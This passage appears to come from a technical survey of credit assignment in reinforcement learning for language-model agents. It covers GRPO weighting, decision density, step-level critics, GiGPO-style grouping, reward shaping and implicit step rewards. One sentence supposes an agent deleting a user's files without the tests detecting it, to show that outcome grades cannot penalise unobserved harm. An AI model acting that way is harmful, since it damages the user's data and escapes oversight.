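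To remove the remaining drops, Li and colleagues shrank an update when clipping had removed a large part of the gradient. They applied this to PPO with step ratios and to GRPO with token ratios, training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Accuracy averaged 53.9% over five benchmarks with step ratios and 55.3% with token ratios, compared with 51.6% for GSPO without the shrinking. The result shows that training can be stable without step ratios, but not that token ratios are better, because the two versions also estimate advantages differently.

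Ren and colleagues have the most direct evidence for using steps. Replacing step ratios with token ratios lowered every score in their tests, for example from 48.1% to 45.7% on a search benchmark with a 4-billion-parameter model. Unlike Li and colleagues, they use the full product of the token ratios and keep a separate advantage for each token. They do not state their clip width, although a product over hundreds of tokens is very sensitive to it. They ran each method only once per model size, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

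LOOP and Ren et al. reach opposite conclusions about token and step ratios, using different models, tasks and advantages. No experiment here varies the ratio, the clip width and the advantage separately on the same task, which would be needed to explain the disagreement.

Some developers avoid the question by making only one update per batch. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its agents this way with LOOP. All the ratios then equal 1, and the method reduces to REINFORCE with a baseline. This needs more trajectories per update, and it doesn't remove the numerical difference between the program that generates text and the one that computes gradients. The search agent in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) handles that difference with a ratio for the whole sequence, even though its loss is an average over tokens.

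## What it costs to give every step the same score

The simplest way to train an agent on the outcome of an attempt is to grade the whole attempt and apply that grade to every step. Each action then gets the same weight in the gradient, whether it decided the outcome or made no difference. The gradient is right on average, but individual estimates can be so noisy that it takes far more attempts to average out the noise.

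### Weights from a group of attempts

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a model to answer mathematics questions. PPO, the standard method at the time, needs a critic, usually a second model about as large as the policy. Such a critic takes up a lot of memory, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token when the only reward comes with the last one. GRPO uses other answers to the same question as the baseline instead. The model answers each question $G$ times (64 times in that work), and answer $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the weight

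$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token of an answer gets the answer's weight, and in the version for agents, every step gets the trajectory's weight. Suppose an agent attempts to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives a successful attempt a weight of 1.73 and a failed one $-0.58$. If a successful attempt took 20 steps, all 20 get 1.73, including any in which the agent tried to open a file that doesn't exist.

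*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each reasoning step. It normalises all the step rewards in the group together and weights each token by the sum of the normalised rewards that follow. This requires a second model to grade the steps, whereas copying one score to every step requires only a final result. A separate problem is that the original objective averages over the tokens of each answer, which gives short correct answers larger updates, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out.

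### Why one weight per attempt is right on average

If we leave out the division for now and set the baseline $b_i$ to the average return of the other $G-1$ attempts, the weight $R_i - b_i$ differs from the return-to-go only by $b_i$ and the rewards from before the action. Neither depends on the choice of $a_t$, so both contribute zero to the gradient on average, as in the derivation of the policy gradient.

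The group mean isn't quite independent of the action because it includes the attempt's own return. This only changes the size of the update, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove in one line:

$$R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

With eight attempts the expected gradient is 7/8 of its proper length, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up for.

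He, Xia and colleagues (2025) use this property to defend whole-response rewards in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They assume that each token has a true but unknown reward, and that these sum to the response reward. Their *Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem* states that the response reward alone is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient, whatever the token rewards are. The proof adds the earlier rewards to $Q$ as a baseline, which turns $Q$ into the expected reward of the complete response. This reverses the removal of earlier rewards, and it works equally well with steps in place of tokens.

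The theorem requires the final grade to equal the sum of everything that matters along the way. If an agent deletes a user's files and the tests don't detect it, no way of distributing the test result across the steps will discourage the deletion. He et al. also concede that methods with a separate baseline for each state may learn more efficiently. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time after a bad guess. With a baseline of 0.8, the weight after a bad guess averages $-0.4$ over the agent's possible next actions. Training therefore tends to discourage all of these actions, including good ones, and this effect disappears only when averaged over many attempts.

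### What the division changes

Dividing by the standard deviation looks like a change of scale, and He and colleagues say that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. That would be true if every task had the same standard deviation. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a large group, however, a task with success probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that the gradient for such a task is then

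$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over tasks instead of the average success rate. For a single task, both objectives have the same best policy, since the arcsine rises with $p$. With several tasks, they make different trade-offs. Suppose an update raises success on one task from 50% to 53% and lowers it on another from 5% to 3%. The average success rate rises by half a percentage point, but the arcsine objective falls, because it gains 0.06 on the first task and loses 0.10 on the second.

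The effect is weaker in small groups. Davis and Recht also derive the exact factor that multiplies $\nabla p$ for any group size. In a very large group, the factor is 2.0 for a task with 50% success and 4.6 for one with 5%. In a group of eight, the factors are about 1.9 and 2.5. With a group that small, the update in the example would count as a very small gain.

Hard tasks lose weight in small groups because all the attempts often fail, which makes every weight in the group zero. When $p$ is 5%, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight would have all successes or all failures. Some training systems discard such groups. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), the remaining groups then give too little weight to correct answers to hard questions, and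 the division doesn't fix this. But if the system replaces the discarded groups with new tasks drawn at random, only the size of the expected update changes, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other transformation, to the success rate itself. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also gives evidence that the division can do harm when outcomes are partly random. Models trained with GRPO to predict the probabilities of random events became extremely overconfident, while those trained with PPO, or with GRPO without the division, were well calibrated. A developer who wants to maximise the expected return can leave the division out.

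### Noise from steps that make no difference

Even without the division, copying the same weight to every step adds noise to the gradient estimate. Suppose a coding agent can run either the whole test suite or just the failing test, picks each half the time, and is equally likely to fix the bug either way. The score of this choice is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, depending on the command. In a successful attempt with the weight 1.73, the step adds $+0.87$ or $-0.87$ to the gradient estimate. These contributions cancel on average, but each successful attempt still pushes up the probability of whichever command the agent ran. The true advantage of either command is zero, so a method that used it would add nothing for this step.

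This noise can be several times larger than the signal in an attempt of 50 steps. Suppose each step is a choice between two equally likely actions, and the return is 1 if the agent takes the right action at one decisive step and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0.5 and no division, the weight is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. The decisive step always contributes 0.25, either as $0.5 \times 0.5$ or as $(-0.5) \times (-0.5)$. Each of the other 49 steps contributes $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ at random. If one parameter influences all 50 choices equally, the noise in its gradient has a standard deviation of $0.25 \times \sqrt{49} = 1.75$, seven times the signal.

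Averaging over $n$ attempts divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 4,900 attempts to reduce the noise to a tenth of the signal. With exact advantages, a single attempt gives exactly 0.25. Both estimators are unbiased, so the theorem of He and colleagues applies equally to both and doesn't show that one needs thousands of times as much data as the other.

### Decision density

Pernot and Retault (2026) analyse the general form of this effect in *Drowning in Routine*. They call a state *routine* if the distribution of the return is the same for every action the policy might take there, and *critical* otherwise. Deciding whether a bug is in the parser or the optimiser is usually critical. Once the agent has decided to look at the test failures, choosing between rerunning the tests and reading a saved log is close to routine. The *decision density* $\rho$ is the expected number of critical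 steps divided by the total number of steps $T$.

The definition requires equal return distributions, not just equal averages, because GRPO's weight isn't linear in the return. Two actions with the same expected return could still get different average weights. When the distributions are equal, every action in a routine state has the same average weight. Since the average score is zero, routine steps then add nothing to the expected gradient. In any one attempt, however, the copied weight at a routine step usually isn't zero, whereas an exact advantage always is.

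To see how the noise grows, Pernot and Retault keep the number of critical steps fixed and add routine ones. The expected gradient stays about the same size for both estimators. So does the variance with exact step-level advantages, but the variance with copied weights grows in proportion to $T$. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the size of the expected gradient divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. Comparing the two estimators gives

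$$\frac{\text{signal-to-noise with step-level advantages}}{\text{signal-to-noise with copied weights}} \;\propto\; \sqrt{T} \;\propto\; \rho^{-1/2}.$$

If the density falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20, the benefit of exact advantages doubles. Variance grows linearly, not quadratically as in the worst case Jang describes, because the theorem assumes that the scores of routine steps aren't aligned with each other.

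The analysis also assumes that attempts in a group have different returns, since otherwise all the weights are zero, and that the agent varies its routine actions. If the agent runs the full test suite 99% of the time, the variance of the score is 0.0099 instead of 0.25, and the step adds about 25 times less noise. Policies often become more predictable during training, so the problem may shrink by itself. Pernot and Retault therefore treat $\rho^{-1/2}$ as an upper limit on how fast the benefit can grow.

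### A test in an artificial tree

Pernot and Retault tested the prediction in *Diluted Doors*, an environment with an adjustable density. The agent goes through four critical states, each with four doors, one of which is correct. Each door leads to $L$ routine states, each with four equivalent paths. The final reward is the fraction of critical states in which the agent chose the correct door. An attempt has $4(1+L)$ steps and a density of $1/(1+L)$, where $L$ ranges from 0 to 50. The policy is a transformer with 30,000 parameters.

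The first experiment measured gradients before any training, when the exact advantages are easy to calculate. The second counted the updates needed for the average reward to reach 0.9, using advantages estimated from extra simulated attempts.

| | Density 1 ($T = 4$) | Density 1/51 ($T = 204$) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise, step-level relative to copied | 2.3 | 17.4 |
| Updates needed with copied weights | about 77 | 225 |
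| Updates needed with step-level advantages | about 77 | 102 |

The signal-to-noise ratio followed a power law in the density of critical steps with an exponent of $-0.508$, close to the predicted $-0.5$. The saving in training was much smaller. At the lowest density, step-level advantages reduced the number of updates needed by a factor of about 2.1, and when every step was critical they made no difference.

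Pernot and Retault conclude that the density of decisions, rather than length alone, determines how much copying hurts. Their experiment can't separate the two because the number of critical states was always four, so density fell exactly as length rose. Length alone may explain the result, because a copied weight also includes the luck of all the other critical steps. If each choice has its own parameters and the agent starts by choosing at random, the ratio in this environment is roughly $\sqrt{1.5\,T - 0.5}$, however many of the steps are critical. This gives 2.3 for 4 steps and 17.5 for 204, almost exactly the measured values. An attempt with 204 critical doors should therefore show the same gap as one with four doors and 200 routine steps. These results don't support their advice that a critic is unlikely to be worthwhile in long tasks with a high density of decisions.

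The count of updates also leaves out the computation needed to estimate the advantages. For every state the agent visited, the system ran eight new attempts from that state to the end. With 204 steps, this adds about 1,600 runs for each original attempt, which takes far more computation than halving the number of updates could save. A learned critic would need less computation but would be less accurate. The experiments included no language-model agents, and Pernot and Retault note that no one has yet measured the decision density of real agents.

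### The limit set by critic error

If the estimated advantage is the true one plus an error, routine steps no longer contribute exactly zero. Each adds its error times its score. For errors that average out to zero in the gradient, Pernot and Retault show that the benefit of step-level advantages becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the critic's errors add to the gradient per step. With a density of 0.02 and no error, this expression is 7.1. An error variance of 0.02 lowers it to 5, and one of 0.1 to 2.9. In the last case it can't exceed 3.2 even if the density falls to zero. A critic is therefore most useful when few steps matter, but those are also the tasks where its errors do the most damage.

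Systematic errors are worse than random ones, and the formula doesn't cover them. If a critic consistently overrates running the full test suite, the agent will learn to run it, and more data won't correct the mistake. Giving every step the same score doesn't introduce this bias. Methods that estimate a separate weight for each step have to keep both random and systematic errors small.

### What final outcomes can reveal

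The noise in a gradient estimate depends on how a method uses its data, but the data also limit how much even the best possible method could learn. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare two sets of stored trajectories, one with the reward of every step (*process supervision*) and one with only the total (*outcome supervision*). They fit a reward model to the totals so that its predictions for single steps add up as closely as possible to the observed total of each trajectory. An algorithm designed for step rewards can then use those predictions.

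Their main theorem bounds the error in the predicted return of a new policy. With $n$ stored trajectories it is at most of the order of

$$T^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The *coverage* coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any state and action more often than the policy that collected the data. Guarantees for algorithms that see the true step rewards depend on the same coefficient. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome supervision is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in $T$.

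This is surprising because errors can cancel in a total. A reward model might rate one step too high and another too low, and a new policy might take only the overrated step. One would therefore expect to need stored data that cover the new policy's whole trajectories. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 actions as the policy that collected the data, it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times more likely to produce the whole trajectory. The proof avoids this factor by using states that many trajectories share. Every way of reaching such a state can combine with every way of continuing from it. The model's totals can fit all these combinations only if its error before the state is nearly the same for every way of reaching it, and its error after the state is nearly the same for every way of continuing.

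This argument is much weaker for language-model agents. When the state is the full history, trajectories that diverge never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories, so the million reappears in $C$. The two kinds of supervision remain comparable, but the guarantee for either may require an impossible amount of data. The polynomial factor is also large. To keep the bound constant, $n$ has to grow with $T^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps.

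The theorem also concerns rewards, whereas the noise in GRPO comes from not knowing the advantages. With a terminal reward, the true reward of every earlier step is zero, so knowing these rewards wouldn't help the agent identify which steps had helped. The method that achieves the bound learns a separate reward for each step, so the result doesn't show that copying one weight to every step is efficient.

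Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any fixed policy $\mu$ can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. By the performance-difference lemma, the advantages collected by a policy $\pi$ sum on average to $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$, and $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$. Action values don't have this property. Suppose an agent takes two actions. The first leads either to a state where a good second action earns 1 and a bad one earns 0, or to a safe state where every action earns 0.8. If $\mu$ chooses at random, the action values along the best path are 0.5 and 1, which sum to 1.5. Along the safe path they are 0.8 and 0.8, which sum to 1.6, so an agent rewarded with action values would take the worse path. The advantages rank the paths correctly, summing to 0.35 along the best path and 0.15 along the safe one.

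An agent that collects its own data can also need far more attempts to learn from totals than from step rewards. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns from totals almost as efficiently as from step rewards, provided that a single distribution over states and actions can cover what all the candidate policies do. But they also construct two-step problems, with rewards that depend on $d$ features, where this efficiency is lost. The number of attempts needed to find a good policy grows roughly with $d^2$ when the learner sees step rewards, but at least exponentially with $d$ when it sees only totals, even though it knows exactly how the environment responds to each action.

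## Estimating a separate weight for each step

If the exact advantages were known, steps that make no difference would add no noise to the gradient. In practice, a training system has to estimate the advantages. It can use the later rewards of the same attempt, a learned critic, new attempts from the same point, or other attempts that passed through the same state. It can also add artificial rewards at intermediate steps.

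### The return-to-go

The return-to-go $G_t$ needs only the rewards of the sampled attempt. It gives an unbiased gradient, but each step's weight also includes the randomness of everything that happens after that step. If the only reward comes at the end, $G_t = R(\tau)$ at every step, so every step gets the outcome of the whole attempt as its weight.

The return-to-go is more useful when intermediate steps also earn rewards. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to write and revise GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and scores every version. Each version's weight comes from the discounted sum of its own score and those of later versions. With $\gamma = 0.5$, three successive versions that score 0, 0.4 and 1 have discounted returns of 0.45, 0.9 and 1. The first version gets credit despite scoring 0 because the model went on to improve it.

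Discounting a terminal reward also gives each step a different weight, but that weight depends only on how many steps remain before the trajectory ends. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first action gets a weight of 0.70 if the agent succeeds in 8 steps and 0.32 if it succeeds in 23.

### A critic at the step boundaries

A critic $\hat V$ predicts the expected return-to-go from a state. Comparing its predictions before and after an action gives the *temporal-difference residual*

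$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

where $\hat V$ is zero once the attempt has ended. If the critic is exact, $\delta_t$ averages to the advantage of the action. Systematic errors in the critic bias the gradient.

*Generalised advantage estimation*, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, reduces this dependence on the critic by including later residuals with decreasing weights:

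$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the step's own residual. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $G_t - \hat V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline and its errors add noise but no bias. Values in between balance bias against noise.

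Suppose the critic predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 before the three steps of an attempt that succeeds. With $\gamma = 1$, the residuals are 0.3, $-0.1$ and 0.3.

| $\lambda$ | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The middle step lowered the critic's predicted chance of success. Only the estimate with $\lambda = 0$ gives that step a negative weight, which is correct if the critic's predictions are accurate.

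Standard PPO runs this recursion over tokens, which multiplies credit by $\lambda$ at every token. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and actions of 200 tokens, a residual from one step later has a weight of $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, and the model could shrink this weight further by writing longer actions. When the recursion runs over steps, the same residual has a weight of 0.95, and the residual from the last of 20 steps still has a weight of 0.38 in the first step's advantage.

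The step version needs the critic only at the boundaries between steps. Ren and colleagues show this by adding up the token residuals within a step: every prediction made partway through the action cancels, which leaves the step's reward and the difference between the values at its two ends. For given boundary values, the length of the action no longer matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, use the same estimator. They read the critic's prediction at the last token before the action begins and give the resulting advantage to every token of the action. Ren and colleagues also let the weights vary within the step:

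$$\hat A_{t,i} = \hat A_t + \beta\,\big(\hat A^{\text{local}}_{t,i} - \text{mean}_j\, \hat A^{\text{local}}_{t,j}\big).$$

The local estimates apply the same recursion to the tokens of one step. Subtracting their mean keeps the average weight of the step at $\hat A_t$.

The idea of a critic for whole steps predates these two methods. *T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces it through ArCHer (2024) and Turn-PPO (2026), which both learn critics that predict the expected return for each turn.

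Ren and colleagues support the choice of steps with measurements from one training run of a search agent. Over 2,048 attempts, differences between step averages made up a median of 89.5% of the variance in the critic's predictions within an attempt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because predictions can give a high percentage without jumping at step boundaries. Attempts averaged about eight steps, and a prediction that rose at a constant rate over eight equally long steps would give $1 - 1/8^2$, or 98%. The two attempts that Ren and colleagues plot do show fairly flat predictions within steps and larger changes between them. But the measurement doesn't test whether the critic's predictions are accurate.

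### New attempts from intermediate states

A training system can avoid the critic by rerunning the agent, as Pernot and Retault did in their artificial tree. The system restores the environment to state $s_t$, lets the current policy finish the task $K$ times and averages the returns to get an unbiased estimate of $V(s_t)$. To estimate the advantage, it does the same from $s_{t+1}$, adds $r_t$ and subtracts the first average.

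The estimate is noisy unless $K$ is large. If the agent succeeds about half the time and $K = 8$, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.25. This makes it hard to detect an action that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 takes 200 attempts from each state. Even with $K = 8$, evaluating every state of a 20-step attempt takes about 1,680 extra steps, 84 times as many as the attempt itself, if each continuation runs to the same step limit. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, reject the method for agents because of this extra computation.

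The environment must also allow exact copies. In a mathematics problem, the state is only text, which is easy to copy, and Math-Shepherd (2024) used sampled continuations in this way to label reasoning steps. A coding agent's state includes files and running processes, and copying it cannot undo a request that the agent has already sent to an outside server. ARPO (2026) samples fewer continuations by branching only at some points, chosen by how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. The branches can be compared fairly because they share an exact history, but the steps between branching points still share a weight.

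### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation without any extra runs. The method of Feng and colleagues, GiGPO, collects all the steps in a group of attempts that have the same observation and compares the discounted returns that followed. The weight of an action is the sum of two advantages:

$$\hat A(a_t) = \hat A^{\text{attempt}} + \omega\, \hat A^{\text{step}}(a_t).$$

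The first term is GRPO's comparison of whole attempts. The second is the action's discounted return-to-go minus the average over all steps with the same observation. The system can also divide each term by its group's standard deviation. Feng and colleagues set $\omega = 1$.

They illustrate the method with WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. In one attempt the agent opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another it clicks "next page" and fails. The results page occurs three times. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a group of only these two attempts and no division, the weights are:

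| Action | Discounted return | Step advantage | Attempt advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Right item | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

The right item ranks first, as Feng and colleagues point out, but the wrong item gets almost the same weight. Only discounting separates the two, so they tie when $\gamma = 1$. To learn that opening the wrong item is a mistake, GiGPO would need attempts that opened it and then failed.

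The example also shows a small bias. The baseline for the first click includes the return after the second click, which happened only because the agent came back from the wrong item, so the baseline depends on the action. The average also includes the step's own return. As in GRPO, this shrinks the expected weight, but here the amount depends on how often the state occurs. A step keeps 90% of its expected weight if its state occurs ten times and gets zero weight if its state occurs once.

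The attempt advantage still covers states that occur only once, but in principle it also brings back the noise from copying one outcome to every step. With $\gamma = 1$, no division and a proper baseline, both terms have expected gradients in the same direction, so adding the attempt advantage increases variance without changing that direction. Experimental results differ on which effect is larger. Feng and colleagues found that removing either term substantially lowered success. In a later variant of the method, restoring the attempt advantage lowered success on household tasks and had mixed effects on WebShop.

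GiGPO adds very little computation time. Grouping and comparing the steps took 0.54 seconds of an iteration that otherwise lasted 363 seconds, or about 0.15%. The method works as long as observations repeat. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one step. Early in training, more than a fifth of the groups had at least ten members, which suggests that some of the repetition came from poor play, such as loops and invalid actions. If nothing repeats, the step advantage is zero everywhere and the method becomes GRPO. A coding agent that edits different lines and reads different error messages may be close to that case.

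### Equal observations with different histories

GiGPO matches steps by their current observation rather than by the full history that serves as the state. Suppose the task is to put a cooled pot on a stove. In two attempts, the agent stands in front of the stove holding a pot and sees the same text, but it has cooled the pot only in the first. It puts the pot down both times, and the return is 1 in the first attempt and 0 in the second. GiGPO gives this same action a step advantage of $+0.5$ in the first attempt and $-0.5$ in the second, although the difference in return comes from what happened earlier.

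In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared GiGPO's advantages during training with those from groups whose observations matched over the whole history window that the agent could read. They found substantial differences, and even larger ones for GRPO. They call these differences a bias, which is correct for the advantage of a single step. For the expected gradient, the differences are mostly noise, because an average over attempts with the same observation is a valid baseline if it doesn't depend on the current action. Dividing by each group's standard deviation does change the expected gradient, as it does in GRPO.

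With a window of four earlier steps, only 19% of the steps in ALFWorld and 9% in WebShop had at least one match for the whole window, and training on exact matches alone failed. HGPO, the method of He, Feng and colleagues, therefore compares each step within several groups at once. Group $k$ requires the current observation and the $k$ observations before it to match, and its advantage gets a weight proportional to $k+1$. With a window of two steps, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the three advantages are 0.2, 0.1 and $-0.4$, the weighted sum is about $-0.13$, which is negative because of the closest match.

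The accompanying proposition understates the variance. Its formula sums the variances of the separate estimates, each multiplied by its squared weight, which would be correct if the estimates were uncorrelated. But each group contains the next, and all of them use the same return for the step in question, so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, focus on the steps that have no useful comparison. When they required histories to match, 44.5% of the steps in ALFWorld and 33.7% in WebShop got a step advantage of zero, because no other step matched or because all the matching steps had the same return. Their method, ProGPO, adds a second signal:

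$$\hat A^{\text{transition}}_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

This is the residual $\delta_t$ with $\gamma = 1$ and no immediate reward. ProGPO estimates $\hat V$ by averaging the returns of matching steps in the current batch, without training a critic. If too few steps match, it adds steps whose internal representations in the model are similar. The signal is often missing too, because it needs a value for both states. With the signal added, 33.1% of the steps in ALFWorld and 22.3% in WebShop still had a weight of zero.

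ProGPO averages the values from shorter and longer matching histories, weighting each by

$$\frac{n}{\sigma^2 + 0.001},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps in the group and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their returns. This can put too much trust in small groups. Three matching steps that all ended in failure have a variance of zero and get a weight of 3,000. Twenty steps of which half ended in success get a weight of about 80, if we ignore discounting. The three failures then make up 97% of the combined value, although three failures in a row are quite likely even for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time.

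### Shrinking unreliable comparisons

Even with a fair comparison, the return after an action depends on many later choices. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which two attempts correctly select the same flavour on the same product page. One finishes in 8 steps, while the other browses more pages and finishes in 23. GiGPO gave the same click a weight of 3.33 in the shorter attempt and $-1.51$ in the longer one.

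AdaStep multiplies each step advantage by a factor $w(s)$ that depends on how informative the comparison is in that state. The factor that minimises the expected squared distance between the scaled estimate and the true advantage is

$$w(s) = \frac{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\text{Var}(G_t \mid s,a)\big]}.$$

The numerator measures how much the expected return differs between actions. The other term in the denominator measures how much the return varies after the same action. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time, $w = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64$. If they succeed 60% and 40% of the time, $w = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04$, and the step advantage has almost no effect. In the example with the flavour, AdaStep changed the two weights to 1.07 and 0.35.

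The gradient can be biased even when the squared error is smaller, because states with noisy outcomes now count for less. The attempt advantage limits this bias. Without discounting and division, it contributes the correct expected gradient for every state, and the step advantage contributes $w(s)$ times the same amount. The total is between one and two times the correct contribution, so the direction at each state stays right and only the relative weight of the states changes.

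The derivation assumes that the returns in a group are independent, but returns from repeated visits within one attempt are not. Estimating $w(s)$ also requires at least two different actions with at least two returns each. For groups that have unequal returns but don't meet this requirement, Wang, Wu and colleagues chose $w = 1$ by experiment, which gives full weight to the comparisons with the least evidence. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success on WebShop was 82.4% with $w = 1$, 80.1% with $w = 0$ and 77.0% with $w$ set to the average of the other groups. The rule for these small groups therefore matters as much as the formula, since the 5.4-point gap between the best and worst choices is larger than AdaStep's reported gain of 4.8 points over GiGPO.

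### Rewards for getting closer to the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that *potential-based shaping*, which adds $F_t = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each step's reward, leaves the best policies unchanged. If the potential $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every attempt, the added rewards cancel from any step onwards, not only over the whole attempt:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\,\big[r_k + \gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k - \Phi(s_t).$$

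Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s_t)$, so the advantages don't change. With the full return-to-go, shaping is equivalent to subtracting $\Phi$ as a baseline. With an estimator that gives little weight to distant rewards, it has a further effect because it moves information about the outcome closer to the action. A poor $\Phi$ can then bias the gradient in the same way as a poor critic.

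Zhang, He and colleagues derive the potential from past successes. Their method, T2SPO, labels every state in a successful attempt with the number of steps that remained. A pretrained prediction model, TabPFN, takes up to 256 of these examples as input and predicts the remaining distance $\hat d$ for the states of new attempts. TabPFN needs no further training, and the examples change as the agent improves. With $\Phi = -\hat d$ and $\gamma = 1$, the shaping reward is the fall in predicted distance, $\hat d_t - \hat d_{t+1}$.

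T2SPO rescales this number before adding it to the step's GRPO weight. Suppose the distance falls from 6 to 4. T2SPO applies an inverse hyperbolic sine to the difference of 2, which gives 1.44, and divides by the typical size of these values in the batch. If that size is 0.8, the result is 1.8. T2SPO then clips values at $\pm 5$, which leaves 1.8 unchanged, and multiplies by 0.1, so it adds 0.18 to the weight. It sets the signal to zero where it has too few examples, and in ALFWorld also where the observation didn't change.

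Zhang, He and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds because of the normalisation, the gating and their special rules for the last step. The guarantee requires $\Phi = 0$ at every ending, so an agent that gave up with 10 steps to go would receive a final shaping reward of 10. T2SPO's rule for failed attempts sensibly removes this reward, but the agent then keeps the credit for any progress it made before failing.

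The GRPO version would lose the guarantee even without these changes. It adds only the step's own $F_t$ to the weight, but the shaping rewards cancel only if the later ones are included too. The agent therefore learns to reach states with a short predicted distance, which doesn't always lead to success. Suppose one action leads to a state where 10% of attempts succeed, after 3 more steps, and another leads to a state where 90% succeed, after 8 more steps. A predictor trained only on successful attempts will predict a shorter distance for the first state, so the first action will get the larger $F_t$.

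Adding failed attempts, with the step limit as their distance, should help with this. Doing so raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success in ALFWorld from 83.6% to 89.3%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it made almost no difference in ALFWorld and lowered success in WebShop from 73.7% to 68.2%. In a separate test, the predictor's average error was 0.82 steps at the main setting, but the test contained only states from successful WebShop attempts, so it couldn't show whether the predictor recognises dead ends.

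### Implicit step rewards

A distance to success makes little sense in a conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, learn step rewards from comparisons between attempts instead. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the policy and defines the reward of an action as

$$r_\phi(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

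An action gets a positive reward if the second model finds it more likely than the previous policy did. The training data are pairs of a better attempt $\tau^+$ and a worse attempt $\tau^-$ at the same task. Training makes the first score higher than the second by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\sum_t r_\phi(s_t^+, a_t^+) - \sum_t r_\phi(s_t^-, a_t^-)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The system then normalises the step rewards across all attempts at the task and adds them, with a weight, to the attempt advantage.

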